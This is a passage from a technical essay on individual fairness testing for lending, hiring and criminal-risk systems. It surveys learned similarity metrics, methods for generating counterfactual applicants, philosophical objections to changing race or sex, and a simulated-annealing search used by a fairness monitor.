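In the first row, a difference in postcode still justifies part of a gap. In the last row, an applicant with a clearly better repayment record counts as identical to one with a worse record, because the two differences together match the pattern associated with race. Treating them as identical is reasonable if past lenders caused the weaker records by charging minority borrowers more, but the regression does not show whether they did. If they did not, the monitor will flag a bank for rewarding reliable repayment.

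Yurochkin and colleagues tested the approach on records of about 45,000 people, from which a neural network predicted who earned at least $50,000. They made two copies of each person's record, one listing the person as a husband and the other as a wife, and counted how often both got the same prediction. With an ordinary network, this happened for 84.8 per cent of people. Removing the sensitive subspace from the data before training made the predictions completely independent of recorded sex and race, but raised this figure only to 86.8 per cent, because the estimated directions missed much of this obvious proxy for sex. Yurochkin and colleagues did better by using the distance to find altered records on which the network performed badly and training it on them. That raised the figure to 93.4 per cent, while balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for high and low earners) fell from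 82.9 to 78.9 per cent.

*Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) reports a similar weakness. It used one regression for gender and one for race. It found that removing the subspace improved individual fairness, but a statistical test still rejected the resulting classifier in most repetitions.

### Why distances lose contrast as features multiply

Adding features to a description can make distance less informative. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, with values spread evenly and independently, and distance is the square root of the average squared difference, as in the hiring example. For an applicant who has 0.5 on every feature, the nearest of 4,095 other applicants will typically be about 0.006 away and the furthest almost 0.5 if there are two features. With 100 features, the nearest will be about 0.24 away and the furthest about 0.33. The distances become more alike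 because each one averages many unrelated differences, just as the share of heads varies less over 100 coin tosses than over two.

L∞ also fails when there are many features. With two features, the larger difference between two random people is typically 0.46. With 100 features, the largest is typically 0.92, because almost any two people are near opposite extremes on at least one feature. Few pairs then count as similar, so a rule that constrains only the treatment of similar people constrains almost nothing. Real features are correlated, so 100 of them behave like a smaller number of independent ones, but the largest difference still tends to grow as features are added.

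A monitor can generate a synthetic counterpart as close to the applicant as necessary, which avoids part of the problem. But averaging over features also dilutes important differences. A feature that flips from 0 to 1 moves a person by 0.45 if there are five features and by only 0.10 if there are 100. If that feature records a conviction for fraud, a monitor that uses all 100 will treat an honest applicant and a convicted fraudster as close neighbours and flag a bank for treating them differently. The examiner has to leave out irrelevant features or weight them by relevance, and needs some basis for the weights.

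### Learning the distance from people's judgments

Dwork and colleagues left the choice of distance to regulators or civil rights organisations. Nine years later, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues knew of no widely accepted distance for most tasks. In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020), they proposed inferring one from examples, on the premise that people agree about fairness more often than they disagree.

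One of their methods needs groups of examples that people regard as comparable. It finds the directions in which members of a group differ most and gives those directions zero weight. The other needs pairs that a person has marked as comparable or not. It assumes that a person marks a pair at distance d as comparable with probability 2 ÷ (1 + e^(d²)), which is 100 per cent when d is 0, 54 per cent when d is 1 and under 4 per cent when d is 2. It then looks for the K that makes the actual answers most likely. The first method is more precise if group members differ only in irrelevant ways. Otherwise it also discards relevant differences, and the second method is safer.

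People find some questions about similarity much harder than others. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, imagines a fair-minded expert, the arbiter, who can easily say whether person A is more like B or C but struggles to put a number on the distance between A and B. Her procedure therefore relies mainly on the easy question:

1. Choose one person, r, as a reference point.
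2. Sort everyone else by their distance from r, using only easy questions.
3. Ask for numerical distances from r at a few places in the sorted list, and fill in the rest.
4. Estimate the distance between any two people as the difference between their distances from r.

For Unica's 4,096 applicants, a standard sorting method would need up to about 45,000 easy questions. At ten seconds each, these would take 125 hours. Ilvento also shows how to question the arbiter about a sample of people and, under certain assumptions, extend the result to others. The number of hard questions grows far more slowly than the number of applicants.

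Apart from a small rounding error, the estimate in the last step never exceeds the true distance, but it can be much smaller. Two people equally far from r in opposite directions appear identical. Ilvento reduces the problem by using several reference points and keeping the largest estimate. An underestimate is safe for someone building a fair program because it only makes the rule stricter, but it gives a monitor false flags by lowering the permitted gap.

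Her main results also assume that all arbiters agree and never contradict themselves. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) drops the hard questions and allows mistakes. In its model, the arbiter answers correctly 73 per cent of the time when the two squared distances differ by 1, and 95 per cent of the time when they differ by 3. The algorithm recovered a Mahalanobis distance well enough that a classifier's measured fairness differed by less than 1 per cent between the learned distance and the true one. But a computer generated all the answers from a distance that Olson and colleagues had chosen at random. The set-up implies about 840,000 answers for 120 invented people. The experiment shows that the algorithm can find a consistent distance if the arbiters have one in mind.

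Studies with human raters give reason to doubt that they do. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) used records from Broward County, Florida, where courts used COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Wang and colleagues recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury and kept the 20 who passed their quality checks. Each rated the same 200 defendants on a five-point scale for the risk of another crime within two years. Wang and colleagues assumed that a rater who gave two defendants similar ratings considered them similar, but never asked the raters directly how similar two defendants were.

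The learned distances were clearly better than the Euclidean distance at identifying which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third's, but only slightly better at predicting the ratings. On COMPAS scores, the Euclidean distance got 31 to 40 per cent of such comparisons wrong, and the best learned distance 29 to 38 per cent. Wang and colleagues call this a large margin, but in most cases the improvement was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The judges also differed greatly in what they would do with a rating. Overall, they granted bail to 18.9 per cent of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but individual judges' rates ranged from 0 to 76.5 per cent.

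Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2021), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, asked people directly about equal treatment, without using a distance measure. They showed 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants each, from the same Florida records, and asked whether the two should get the same prediction. The students produced 1,432 requirements of equal treatment, about 33 each. Jung and colleagues then trained a separate model to respect each student's requirements. Some students' requirements barely reduced accuracy, while others' made the model hardly better than guessing. The number of requirements did not fully explain the difference. Among students with about 16 requirements, the models' error rates still varied by nearly eight percentage points.

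*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the distance between defendants should take account of age, sex or race. The study's 234 participants judged 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The defendants in each pair had very similar criminal histories, but a program had classified one as low risk and the other as high risk. One group of participants saw only the criminal histories, and three other groups also saw race, age or sex. Participants rated the opposite predictions as fair in 54.0 per cent of ratings without demographic information, 55.9 per cent with race, 58.5 per cent with age and 54.2 per cent with sex. None of the differences was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the distance should include age and sex but not race, based on legal arguments and participants'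 written reasons, not on these ratings.

The first of those percentages is a bigger problem for the whole approach than the lack of a difference. When participants saw two people who were very similar by the researchers' measure but received opposite predictions, they called the result fair more often than not. Either they did not accept that the two people were alike, or they did not accept that similar people should get similar predictions.

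Collecting judgments is also expensive, so an organisation will have them for only a small fraction of pairs. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for models that learn from networks, such as the links between users of a website. The method trains the model to treat the known similar pairs alike, uses the trained model to guess which other pairs are similar, adds the most probable guesses to the list, and repeats. A pair missing from the list may be dissimilar or just unexamined, so the method does not count its absence as evidence of difference. It also adds some pairs at random, because otherwise the guesses stay close to people already on the list. Salganik and colleagues report that the method improved individual fairness on six networks while preserving accuracy. Guessed similarities are riskier in monitoring than in training, because a wrong guess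 can lead to a false accusation of unfairness.

### Whether the choice of distance already settles what is fair

The philosopher Will Fleisher argues in *What's fair about individual fairness* that individual fairness cannot define fairness, because nobody can choose the distance without first deciding what is fair. He imagines two college applicants from the same school with nearly equal grades and test scores, one of them from a poorer family. A program gives the richer applicant a 90 per cent chance of admission and the poorer one 70 per cent. If family wealth is irrelevant, the two are 0.01 apart and the program is unfair. But the claim that wealth is irrelevant is a moral judgment, and the result of the calculation depends on it. Someone who thinks that good grades mean more when a student has had fewer advantages would choose a different distance, under which the poorer applicant should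 perhaps have the higher chance.

Asking people for their judgments does not avoid the problem. Fleisher points out that human prejudice is often systematic, so it does not average out the way random mistakes do, and a distance learned from prejudiced judges will reproduce it. Jung and colleagues reply that their method is meant to capture what the people consulted believe is fair. They add that anyone who wants a more neutral standard should attend to whom they consult and how, which moves the moral choice to the selection of the judges.

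Fleisher also doubts that a single number can always express similarity. Suppose an admissions officer cannot rank a brilliant but erratic student against a steady one. If the two were equal in merit, a slightly better test result for one would break the tie, but often it does not. Philosophers call such values incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. If a decision depends on such values, every K sets a rate for trading one against the other, although no such rate exists.

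The same hidden choice helps explain why individual and group fairness seem to conflict. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the conflict arises because people don't spell out the assumptions behind each measure and their reasons for using it. Dwork and colleagues' lender failed the group test and passed the individual one only on the assumption that credit scores measure similarity correctly. An examiner who believes past discrimination lowered the minority's scores can choose a distance that corrects for this, and the lender may then fail both tests.

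In a 2021 article on European discrimination law, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell drew a related distinction between fairness measures that preserve existing bias and those that change it. The first kind takes past outcomes as the standard a system should match, while the second does not accept the present distribution of outcomes as neutral. A distance between people can be of either kind. According to *Black Loans Matter* (2020), Mukherjee and colleagues once defined any two people of different races with the same recorded outcome as comparable, and any two people with different outcomes as not comparable. A distance learned from such pairs corrects for race among people with the same outcome, but accepts whatever discrimination helped produce the outcomes. The sensitive subspace discounts differences associated with race even when they predict the outcome, so it can challenge the existing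 pattern, but it may also discard real differences in repayment.

Distance-based tests are still useful despite these problems, and Fleisher himself recommends keeping them as one tool among several. An admissions officer who decides case by case also has to weigh grades against hardship, but need not tell anyone how. Biewer and colleagues require the examiner to write the distances down in the fairness contract, where a rejected applicant's lawyer could ask why a year in a job counts as much as $2,500. This transparency helps most when the distance is simple. A learned Mahalanobis distance over 20 features has 210 weights, most of them for pairs of features, and few applicants could dispute the weight given to a pair. An examiner can also repeat the test with several defensible distances. A flag that appears with all of them does not depend on which one the examiner chose, while a flag that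 appears only when income is measured in dollars suggests that the choice of units produced it.

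## Making the synthetic counterparts

After the examiner chooses a distance and a tolerance function, the monitor still needs a counterpart to compare with the applicant. Researchers make synthetic counterparts in four main ways, and the choice of method can determine whether a system passes or fails.

For example, a bank might lend to anyone who scores at least 50 points. Its system gives one point for each $1,000 of income, one point for each year of work, and a bonus of ten points to anyone who has worked for at least seven years. The application form also asks for sex and household role, but the system ignores both. Rosa, who is 32, has worked for six years and earns $36,000. She scores 42, so the bank refuses her. The table shows one counterpart of each kind.

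| | Sex | Household role | Years of work | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | female | wife | 6 | $36,000 | 42 |
| Flip her recorded sex | male | wife | 6 | $36,000 | 42 |
| Perturb another feature | female | wife | 7 | $36,000 | 53 |
| Change her sex and its assumed effects | male | husband | 8 | $43,000 | 61 |
| Match her with a man | male | husband | 9 | $43,000 | 62 |

### Flipping the protected attribute

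The simplest method is to copy Rosa's record and change only "female" to "male". If the score changes, that field must be the cause. Fairness testers call an input whose outcome changes in this way a discriminatory instance, and many of their tools are built to find as many as possible.

IBM offers a monitor that flips attributes while a system is in use. Every hour it takes the most recent records and resubmits each woman's record as a man's and each man's as a woman's. But it reports a group measure, which does not show which people the system treated differently. Suppose a system approves loans for 60 of 100 women and 70 of 100 men, and would approve 65 of the same women if their records said "male". The monitor pools the real men with the relabelled women, which gives an approval rate of 67.5 per cent. It treats this as the rate women would have under perfect equality and compares it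 with their actual rate of 60 per cent. The five extra approvals among the relabelled women could result from ten women gaining a loan and five losing one, in which case changing the recorded sex would alter the decision for 15 women.

Rosa's flipped copy also scores 42, because the bank's system does not use sex. The two scores would match no matter how much the bonus for seven years of work disadvantaged women as a group. Flipping an attribute detects only direct use of it, so a system that does not receive the attribute always passes, even if it relies on a close proxy.

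The flip also changed Rosa's record to that of a male wife. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) warns that changing sensitive attributes can produce unrealistic tests and false positives. The usual fix is a list of rules, which removes only the contradictions that somebody thought of in advance. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) describes rules of thumb, such as one that stops a married woman from appearing as a husband, but says that some of its counterparts may still be imaginary. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) likewise changes "husband" to "wife" when it changes a man's record to a woman's.

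### Perturbing other features

The monitor of Biewer and colleagues could give Rosa a seventh year of work, which would raise her score by 11 points, one for the year itself and ten for the bonus. If the tolerance function does not allow a gap that large, the monitor has detected an arbitrary cutoff. Flipping Rosa's sex could not reveal this cutoff, because it affects her whatever her sex.

Fairness testers also perturb features, but usually for another purpose. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, describe the standard procedure using two records of five numbers each, in which the first number is the protected attribute:

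- The original pair is (0, 7, 4, 5, 1) and (1, 7, 4, 5, 1).
- The perturbed pair is (0, 2, 8, 5, 3) and (1, 2, 8, 5, 3).

The tester makes the same changes to both records, so they still differ only in the protected attribute. Perturbation here creates new people on whom to test a flip of that attribute, whereas the monitor compares the perturbed record with the original.

Perturbation's main weakness is that it treats features as independent. Someone with one more year of work than Rosa would typically earn a little more, but her counterpart's income is unchanged. This mismatch is trivial after one small change but can become absurd after several.

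### Changing the attribute and whatever it causes

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. To work out what else would have been different, they use a causal model, which is a set of equations stating how each feature depends on others. Here is an invented one for the bank's applicants. F is 1 for women and 0 for men, W is years of work, and I is income in thousands of dollars:

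W = age − 22 − 2F + U₁

I = 24 + 2W − 3F + U₂

According to this model, being a woman reduces an applicant's work history by two years and her income by a further $3,000. U₁ and U₂ stand for everything else that affects a person's work history and pay, and the model assumes that neither depends on sex. The procedure, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps.

1. **Abduction.** Infer U₁ and U₂ from Rosa's record. The model predicts 32 − 22 − 2 = 8 years of work for a woman of her age. She has six, so U₁ = −2. It predicts an income of 24 + 12 − 3 = 33 for a woman with six years of work. She earns 36, so U₂ = 3.
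2. **Action.** Set F to 0 and keep U₁ and U₂ as they are.
3. **Prediction.** Recalculate the rest. W is now 32 − 22 − 2 = 8, and I is 24 + 16 + 3 = 43.

Rosa's counterpart is a man with eight years of work and an income of $43,000. He scores 61 and gets the loan. Under the counterfactual rule of Kusner and colleagues, the bank has treated Rosa unfairly, even though its system ignores sex and would give any man with her income and work history the same score. Func-fairness might allow the gap, because the two records differ by two years of work and $7,000 in income. To apply the counterfactual rule inside the monitor, an examiner would have to set the distance between a person and their causal counterpart to zero and allow no gap at that distance.

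Flips and causal counterparts can contradict each other. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 for members of that race. A member whose liking is 3 then has an aggressiveness of 2. One insurer sets prices by liking for red alone. Another first subtracts 1 for members of the race, which recovers their aggressiveness.

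| | Price for the driver | After flipping race only | After changing race and its effect on liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer that uses liking alone | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Insurer that also uses race | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The insurer that uses race fails the flip test, and the insurer that doesn't use it passes. The causal test gives the opposite results, which are more defensible because the insurer that doesn't use race overcharges members of one race for a risk they do not pose.

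Akash and colleagues use an invented hiring program to show what changing only ethnicity misses. The program hires anyone whose college ranks in the top five, or whose years of experience minus college rank exceeds −5. It never receives ethnicity, so changing ethnicity alone would not change any decision. But in the simulated population, members of one ethnic group attend colleges ranked five places lower than they otherwise would. An applicant with 13 years of experience from the 16th-ranked college is hired, since 13 − 16 = −3. With the other ethnicity, the same applicant would have attended the 21st-ranked college and been rejected, since 13 − 21 = −8. Of 30,000 simulated applicants, 2,250 got a different decision than their counterparts did.

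This sensitivity depends on equations that someone has to supply. In Rosa's case, suppose women in her city have shorter careers for reasons that the examiner doesn't count as effects of sex. Then, without the term −2F in the first equation, her counterpart has six years of work and an income of $39,000. He scores 45, and the bank refuses him too. The earlier score of 61, and therefore the finding that Rosa would have got the loan, depends on a term that may be impossible to confirm from the bank's data.

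Even with the right equations, the first step, abduction, may not give a single answer. If a record shows only whether someone has a job, many values of the unobserved factors fit it. Kusner and colleagues therefore work with a probability distribution over those values, and *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) allows abduction to return a set of values. One applicant can then have many causal counterparts, only some of whom get the loan.

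*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* also uses an action that adds an amount to a feature while its causes continue to affect it. This can fix the mismatch in Rosa's perturbed record. If the examiner adds one year to her work history and uses the second equation to adjust her pay, the counterpart has seven years of work, an income of $38,000 and a score of 55. The examiner still makes only a small change directly, and the other features change as a result.

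Du and Chen use a program, rather than handwritten equations, to estimate a causal graph from the training data and pick out the one feature most strongly affected by the protected attribute. That feature then guides an existing testing tool. In 1,209 of 1,296 experiments, the guided tool found more discriminatory instances than the unguided one. However, Du and Chen also widened the definition of a discriminatory pair so that the two people differ in the selected feature as well as the protected attribute. The second person's value for that feature need not be the one a causal model would predict. If age affects marital status, a single 25-year-old and a married 50-year-old can form a valid pair, and a different outcome may be due entirely to marriage. Some of the extra instances may therefore reflect the looser definition.

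### Finding or generating a member of the other group

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) replaces the causal model with a statistical match. It pairs each member of one group with a member of the other so that the total difference across all pairs is as small as possible, a problem known as optimal transport. Suppose the bank has three female applicants earning $30,000, $36,000 and $45,000, and three male applicants earning $35,000, $43,000 and $60,000. The total difference is smallest when the lowest earners are matched with each other, then the middle earners, then the highest, so Rosa, who earns $36,000, is paired with the man earning $43,000. The man earning $35,000 is closer to her, but pairing them would leave the woman earning $30,000 with a man earning $43,000 or $60,000, which would make the total larger.

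Her counterpart thus depends on who else is in the data. Exact matches change considerably from one sample to another, and they give no counterpart for a new applicant. Black and colleagues therefore approximate the match with a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces records and a second learns to tell them from real ones. They train the first network until its output resembles the target group, with a penalty for changing any record more than necessary. A monitor could use the trained network on applicants who were not in the training data.

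Black and colleagues tried the method on arrest data from Chicago, using a classifier they had deliberately biased by making it rely on narcotics arrests. It marked 3,683 Black people as high risk, and 1,290 of them had a white counterpart marked low risk. Only 4 of the 37,877 Black people marked low risk had a white counterpart marked high risk. To see how much of this could be noise, the researchers matched two groups drawn from an identical distribution and used an intentionally erratic classifier. The outcome changed for 167 people in one direction and 148 in the other, each about 3 per cent of the data. The 1,290 people in Chicago are also about 3 per cent of all the Black people in the data, so their number alone is weak evidence of bias. The stronger evidence is that almost every change went the same way. This is convincing evidence that the classifier is biased, but much less convincing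 evidence that it treated any one of the 1,290 unfairly, because that person's counterpart may be a bad match.

Black and colleagues also compared their matched counterparts with the causal counterparts of Kusner and colleagues, using data on law students. A classifier predicted whether each student would finish in the top half of the class. It gave 811 students a worse prediction than their causal counterpart, and 835 a worse prediction than their matched counterpart. No student got a better prediction than their counterpart under either method. The two groups of students were not identical, and the matched group tended to include Black students with higher grades and test scores.

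The agreement also depends on whether the examiner wants to remove the differences between the groups. In an artificial example, one group has more earlier arrests than the other, and a classifier applies the same rule about arrests to both. Matching flagged 2,572 of the 10,000 people in the first group, because their counterparts had 1.44 fewer arrests on average. The flags make sense if heavier policing caused the extra arrests, but they are mistaken if the arrests are a fair guide to risk. Black and colleagues recommend a different test for the latter case.

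Other researchers use generators to rewrite a record or invent one. *TabChange* (Dahal and Kacker, 2026) trains a network to compress a record while removing every trace of the chosen attribute, then rebuild it with the attribute's other value. For Rosa, the result would be a man who resembles her except in features that go together with sex in the data. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from random numbers instead of a real person. Its generator produces a plausible applicant whom the system almost accepts or almost rejects, and the method then flips the protected attribute. This makes it suitable for testing a system before release, but not for checking Rosa's case. The flip can also still produce inconsistent records, such as a man listed as a wife.

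Xiao and colleagues defend the flip by noting that the protected attributes have an average correlation of only 0.09 with the other features in the census records that Yurochkin and colleagues also used. But an average can hide a strong link, and Dahal and Kacker found that the link between sex and household role was among the strongest in the same data. Generators sometimes miss this link too. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025) reports that every generative model it used for comparison produced male wives and female husbands, which it did not find in the real records.

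### Invented people who could not exist

All four methods can produce implausible people because only a small fraction of possible records could describe a real person. Suppose a form accepts any age from 18 to 68 and any work history from 0 to 50 years. If nobody starts work before 18, half of the combinations are impossible. A 20-year-old with 15 years of work, for example, would have started at five. With ten such restrictions, each independently ruling out half the combinations, a random record would have less than a one in a thousand chance of satisfying them all.

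Keeping the counterpart close to the applicant helps make it plausible, but the direction of the change also matters. If income and years of work are closely correlated, raising both keeps the applicant's combination of the two common, while raising one and lowering the other soon makes it unusual. The Mahalanobis distance computed from the data is much larger for the second change, so it is more useful for judging which counterparts are plausible than which differences are relevant.

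To measure how often a changed record remains plausible, Dahal and Kacker extracted regular patterns from each dataset and counted the changed records that fit them. The table compares plain flips with an older generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds records but does not fully remove the old attribute. The distances are averages over the records that fit the patterns.

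| Records | Attribute changed | Flips that passed | Generated records that passed | Distance after a flip | Distance after generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida defendants | race | 100% | 99.7% | 1.41 | 2.36 |
| Florida defendants | sex | 99.4% | 99.6% | 1.41 | 2.28 |
| US census | race | 100% | 99.9% | 1.41 | 3.26 |
| German borrowers | sex | 45% | 85% | 2.00 | 7.47 |
| German borrowers | age | 43% | 79% | 1.41 | 8.08 |

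Flips are nearly always acceptable for the Florida defendants but fail more than half the time for the German borrowers. Generation appears to produce acceptable counterparts in many of the German cases where flips fail, but the generated counterparts are an average distance of 7.47 from the original applicants. On this measure, changing one category contributes 1.41, and changing all 14 categorical features in the German data would contribute 5.29. A counterpart at a distance of 7.47 is hardly the same applicant, so a different outcome is little evidence about the effect of sex.

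The German figures may also exaggerate the problem. Dahal and Kacker do not report how many of the unaltered records obey the same patterns, and 1,000 borrowers is a small sample for extracting reliable patterns. Their method first checks how closely the attribute is linked to each of the other features, and uses a plain flip if every link is weak. In the German data, every link was weak enough for a plain flip. Either the check misses patterns that involve several features at once, or many real borrowers would fail the plausibility test too.

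Xiao and colleagues instead measured how closely a whole set of test cases matches the real data in its distributions and correlations. Their generator scored between 80 and 83 per cent, and six earlier tools scored between 41 and 74 per cent. They point out that an unrestricted tool may test a case in which a ten-year-old gets a loan. They also give evidence that plausible cases are more useful. They retrained a classifier on the census records separately with test cases from each of several tools, using the same number each time. Before retraining, flipping race changed the outcome for 16.3 per cent of the real records. Retraining with their own cases reduced this to 8.6 per cent, while cases from four other tools left it between 13.1 and 16.0 per cent. Since their tool also picks people near the system's cutoff, plausibility may not explain the whole improvement.

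An examiner can also filter out implausible records. Saha, Aggarwal and Hans (2021), in *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, learn the ranges and relationships in the training data and generate only records that fit them. For example, they would exclude a married person under 20 if the data contain none. But some people do marry at 19, and a system trained without them may well treat them arbitrarily. A filter learned from past applicants keeps the test from finding this kind of unfairness. Saha and colleagues let users add, change or delete the rules, so an examiner could exclude impossible records without excluding rare ones.

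Biewer and colleagues apply no such filter because an overseer can dismiss a false alarm but cannot act on a case that was never flagged. In an admissions office, if a tenth of Unica's 4,096 applicants were falsely flagged, she would need 34 hours to review them at five minutes each. That may be acceptable if the alternative is to miss unfair rejections.

This argument is incomplete because false alarms can also cause missed cases. Suppose Rosa has a plausible counterpart with a fairness score of −3 and an impossible one with a score of −5. The published program returns only the second, so the overseer dismisses the flag and never learns of the first. This may happen often, because machine-learned systems tend to behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data, and large gaps in score may be easiest to find there. Reporting the worst counterpart that passes a plausibility check alongside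 the worst one overall would keep the benefit Biewer and colleagues want and prevent most of these missed cases.

### Whether a person's race or sex can change on its own

Some critics reject the idea behind both flips and causal counterparts. The legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that a person's race can't be changed while everything else about them stays the same. In her view, race is a social category made up of shared meanings, expectations and unequal treatment, not a physical trait that society reacts to. Imagining Rosa's neighbour as "the same person, but white" therefore changes either only something superficial, such as skin colour, or so much that little of the same person remains.

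Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann applied this argument to machine learning in 2020. A causal model like the one for Rosa treats a shorter career as an effect of sex. They object that some of these links are not causal. If a society expects women to interrupt their careers for children, that expectation is part of what it is to be a woman in that society, much as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor. An arrow in a causal diagram can't represent such a relation, because nobody can change one side while holding the other fixed. If they are right, better data couldn't settle whether Rosa's male counterpart should have six years of work or eight.

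The following year Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart made a related point about what counterfactual claims mean. To judge what would have happened if Rosa had been a man, we have to decide what a social category is and which imagined world is most like the real one. Technical work usually leaves both decisions unstated, and they warned that counterfactuals can therefore mislead people about fairness.

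One reply, which the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011, is to study the effect of the race or sex that a decision-maker perceives, instead of the person's actual race or sex. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, changed the name an employer read without changing anybody's race. For a computer program, the equivalent of perception is the content of a field, and an examiner can change "female" to "male" without any theory of what sex is. This makes the flip well defined, but the test covers little, because a program without the field can still disadvantage women.

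Another reply comes from the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, who proposed in 2016 treating race as a bundle of components, such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and wealth, and varying those that can change. The bank's examiner could lengthen Rosa's career, remove a gap in her employment record or change her postcode, one at a time. Each test has a clear result, but the results may not add up to the effect of sex, because the components can interact. Someone also still has to argue that penalising a career gap is a form of sex discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann's critics and defenders can agree on that last point, because no experiment replaces a moral or legal account of what discrimination is.

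Of the four kinds of counterpart, the dispute is most serious for causal ones, which are meant to describe Rosa as she would have been. Matching her with a man doesn't require such a claim, and Black and colleagues say that their results are not proof of causation. Perturbation avoids the issue almost completely. An examiner who compares Rosa with a woman who has worked one year longer only needs to show that the two are similar and that the bank treats them very differently.

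## Searching for the counterpart that reveals the largest gap

Finding a telling counterpart for Rosa was easy because her bank awards its bonus at a known cutoff. An examiner who sees only a system's outputs doesn't know where its cutoffs are, and usually can't try every possible counterpart to find them. Du and Chen list how many inputs eight standard datasets allow, from 9.2 million for a dataset on law students to 4.13 × 10¹⁵ for one with 19 features. At a thousand runs a second, comparing one person with every possible input would take two and a half hours for the first dataset and about 130,000 years for the second.

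In Unica's story, a monitor could compare Alexa with everyone whose university is within ten places of hers, whose grade average is within five steps and whose test result is within ten points, using about 21 × 11 × 21 = 4,851 runs. Most descriptions are longer. With 20 features and only three nearby values for each, the same approach would need about 3.5 billion runs.

For longer descriptions, the monitor looks for the counterpart with the lowest fairness score F. The search uses a score because pass-or-fail results don't show which passing counterparts came close to failing.

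### How the monitor searches

Biewer and colleagues adapted probabilistic falsification, which searches for a rule-breaking input by making random changes guided by a score. Their algorithm, FairnessMonitor, works as follows for one applicant, where ξ (xi) is the fairness score of the current counterpart and ξ′ is that of a proposed one.

1. Take the applicant's own description as the current counterpart and compute ξ.
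2. Record ξ as the lowest score so far.
3. Propose a new counterpart by altering the current one.
4. Run the new counterpart through the decision system and compute ξ′.
5. If ξ′ is the lowest score so far, record it together with the counterpart.
6. Compute α = exp(−β(ξ′ − ξ)) and draw a random number r between 0 and 1. If r is at most α, make the new counterpart the current one. Otherwise keep the old one.
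7. Repeat from step 3 until the time runs out, then return the lowest score and its counterpart.

If the new counterpart has a lower score than the current one, α is above 1 and the search always moves. If it has a higher score, α is between 0 and 1, and the search moves with probability α. Accepting some higher scores lets the search leave a counterpart whose neighbours all score higher, where a search that accepted only improvements would get stuck, so it can reach a much lower score just beyond them. The fifth step records the best find separately, so a bad move can waste time but can't lose a violation.

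The algorithm leaves open how to propose a change. A simple scheme would pick one feature at random and raise or lower it slightly.

For example, John has a skill mark of 0.20 in the altered hiring system. Suppose again that the skill subscore rises evenly, by a total of 0.18, as the mark increases from 0.13 to 0.20. For simplicity, every proposal changes only the skill mark, and β is 100.

| Step | Proposed skill mark | Permitted gap | Observed gap | F | Chance of moving | Random number | Result |
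|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | | | |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.011 | 37% | 0.21 | move |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.055 | 0.077 | −0.022 | 100% | any | move |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.073 | 0.051 | 0.021 | 1% | 0.47 | stay at 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.126 | 0.180 | −0.054 | 100% | any | move |

The first proposal moves away from a violation, because the permitted gap grows by more than the observed one. The search accepts it anyway, since 0.21 is below 0.37, and reaches a violation in the second step. The search rejects the third proposal, which would no longer be a violation. The fourth is Synclair, and the monitor would return Synclair's score of −0.054 if time ran out here. A real search would take longer, because it would also propose changes to the other four marks. If it picked a mark and a direction at random, only one proposal in ten would lower John's skill mark.

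### Choosing β and leaving the starting point

The value of β determines how readily the search accepts a worse counterpart. With β at 1,000, the chance of accepting John's first step falls from 37 per cent to about 1 in 23,000, so a search that moved in steps of 0.01 would almost never leave his own description. With β at 10, the chance is 90 per cent, but the search would also accept the retreat in the third step 65 per cent of the time. With β at zero, the search accepts every step and moves at random.

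Biewer and colleagues allow β to change during the search. Starting with a low β and gradually raising it is called simulated annealing, after the slow cooling of metal. The search covers a wide range at first and later concentrates on the most promising area. No value of β suits every system, because its effect depends on the size of the scores. If the hiring system scored people out of 100 instead of 1, and the examiner multiplied the tolerance function by 100 to match, a β of 100 would behave as a β of 10,000 does on the original scale.

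Other applicants face the same uphill first step as John. In the hiring example, every applicant's own copy has an F of only 0.001, and any counterpart that passes with more than that to spare has a higher score, so the search can get stuck at its starting point. One solution is to make larger changes. A proposal that lowered John's skill mark by 0.03 at once would land directly on a violation, but a search that takes only large steps examines few close counterparts.

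Searching for the lowest normalised score, which divides F by the permitted gap, removes the trap in this example, because the scores then fall steadily as John's skill mark does:

| Skill mark | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.021 | −0.022 | −0.054 |
| Normalised score | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.41 | −0.43 |

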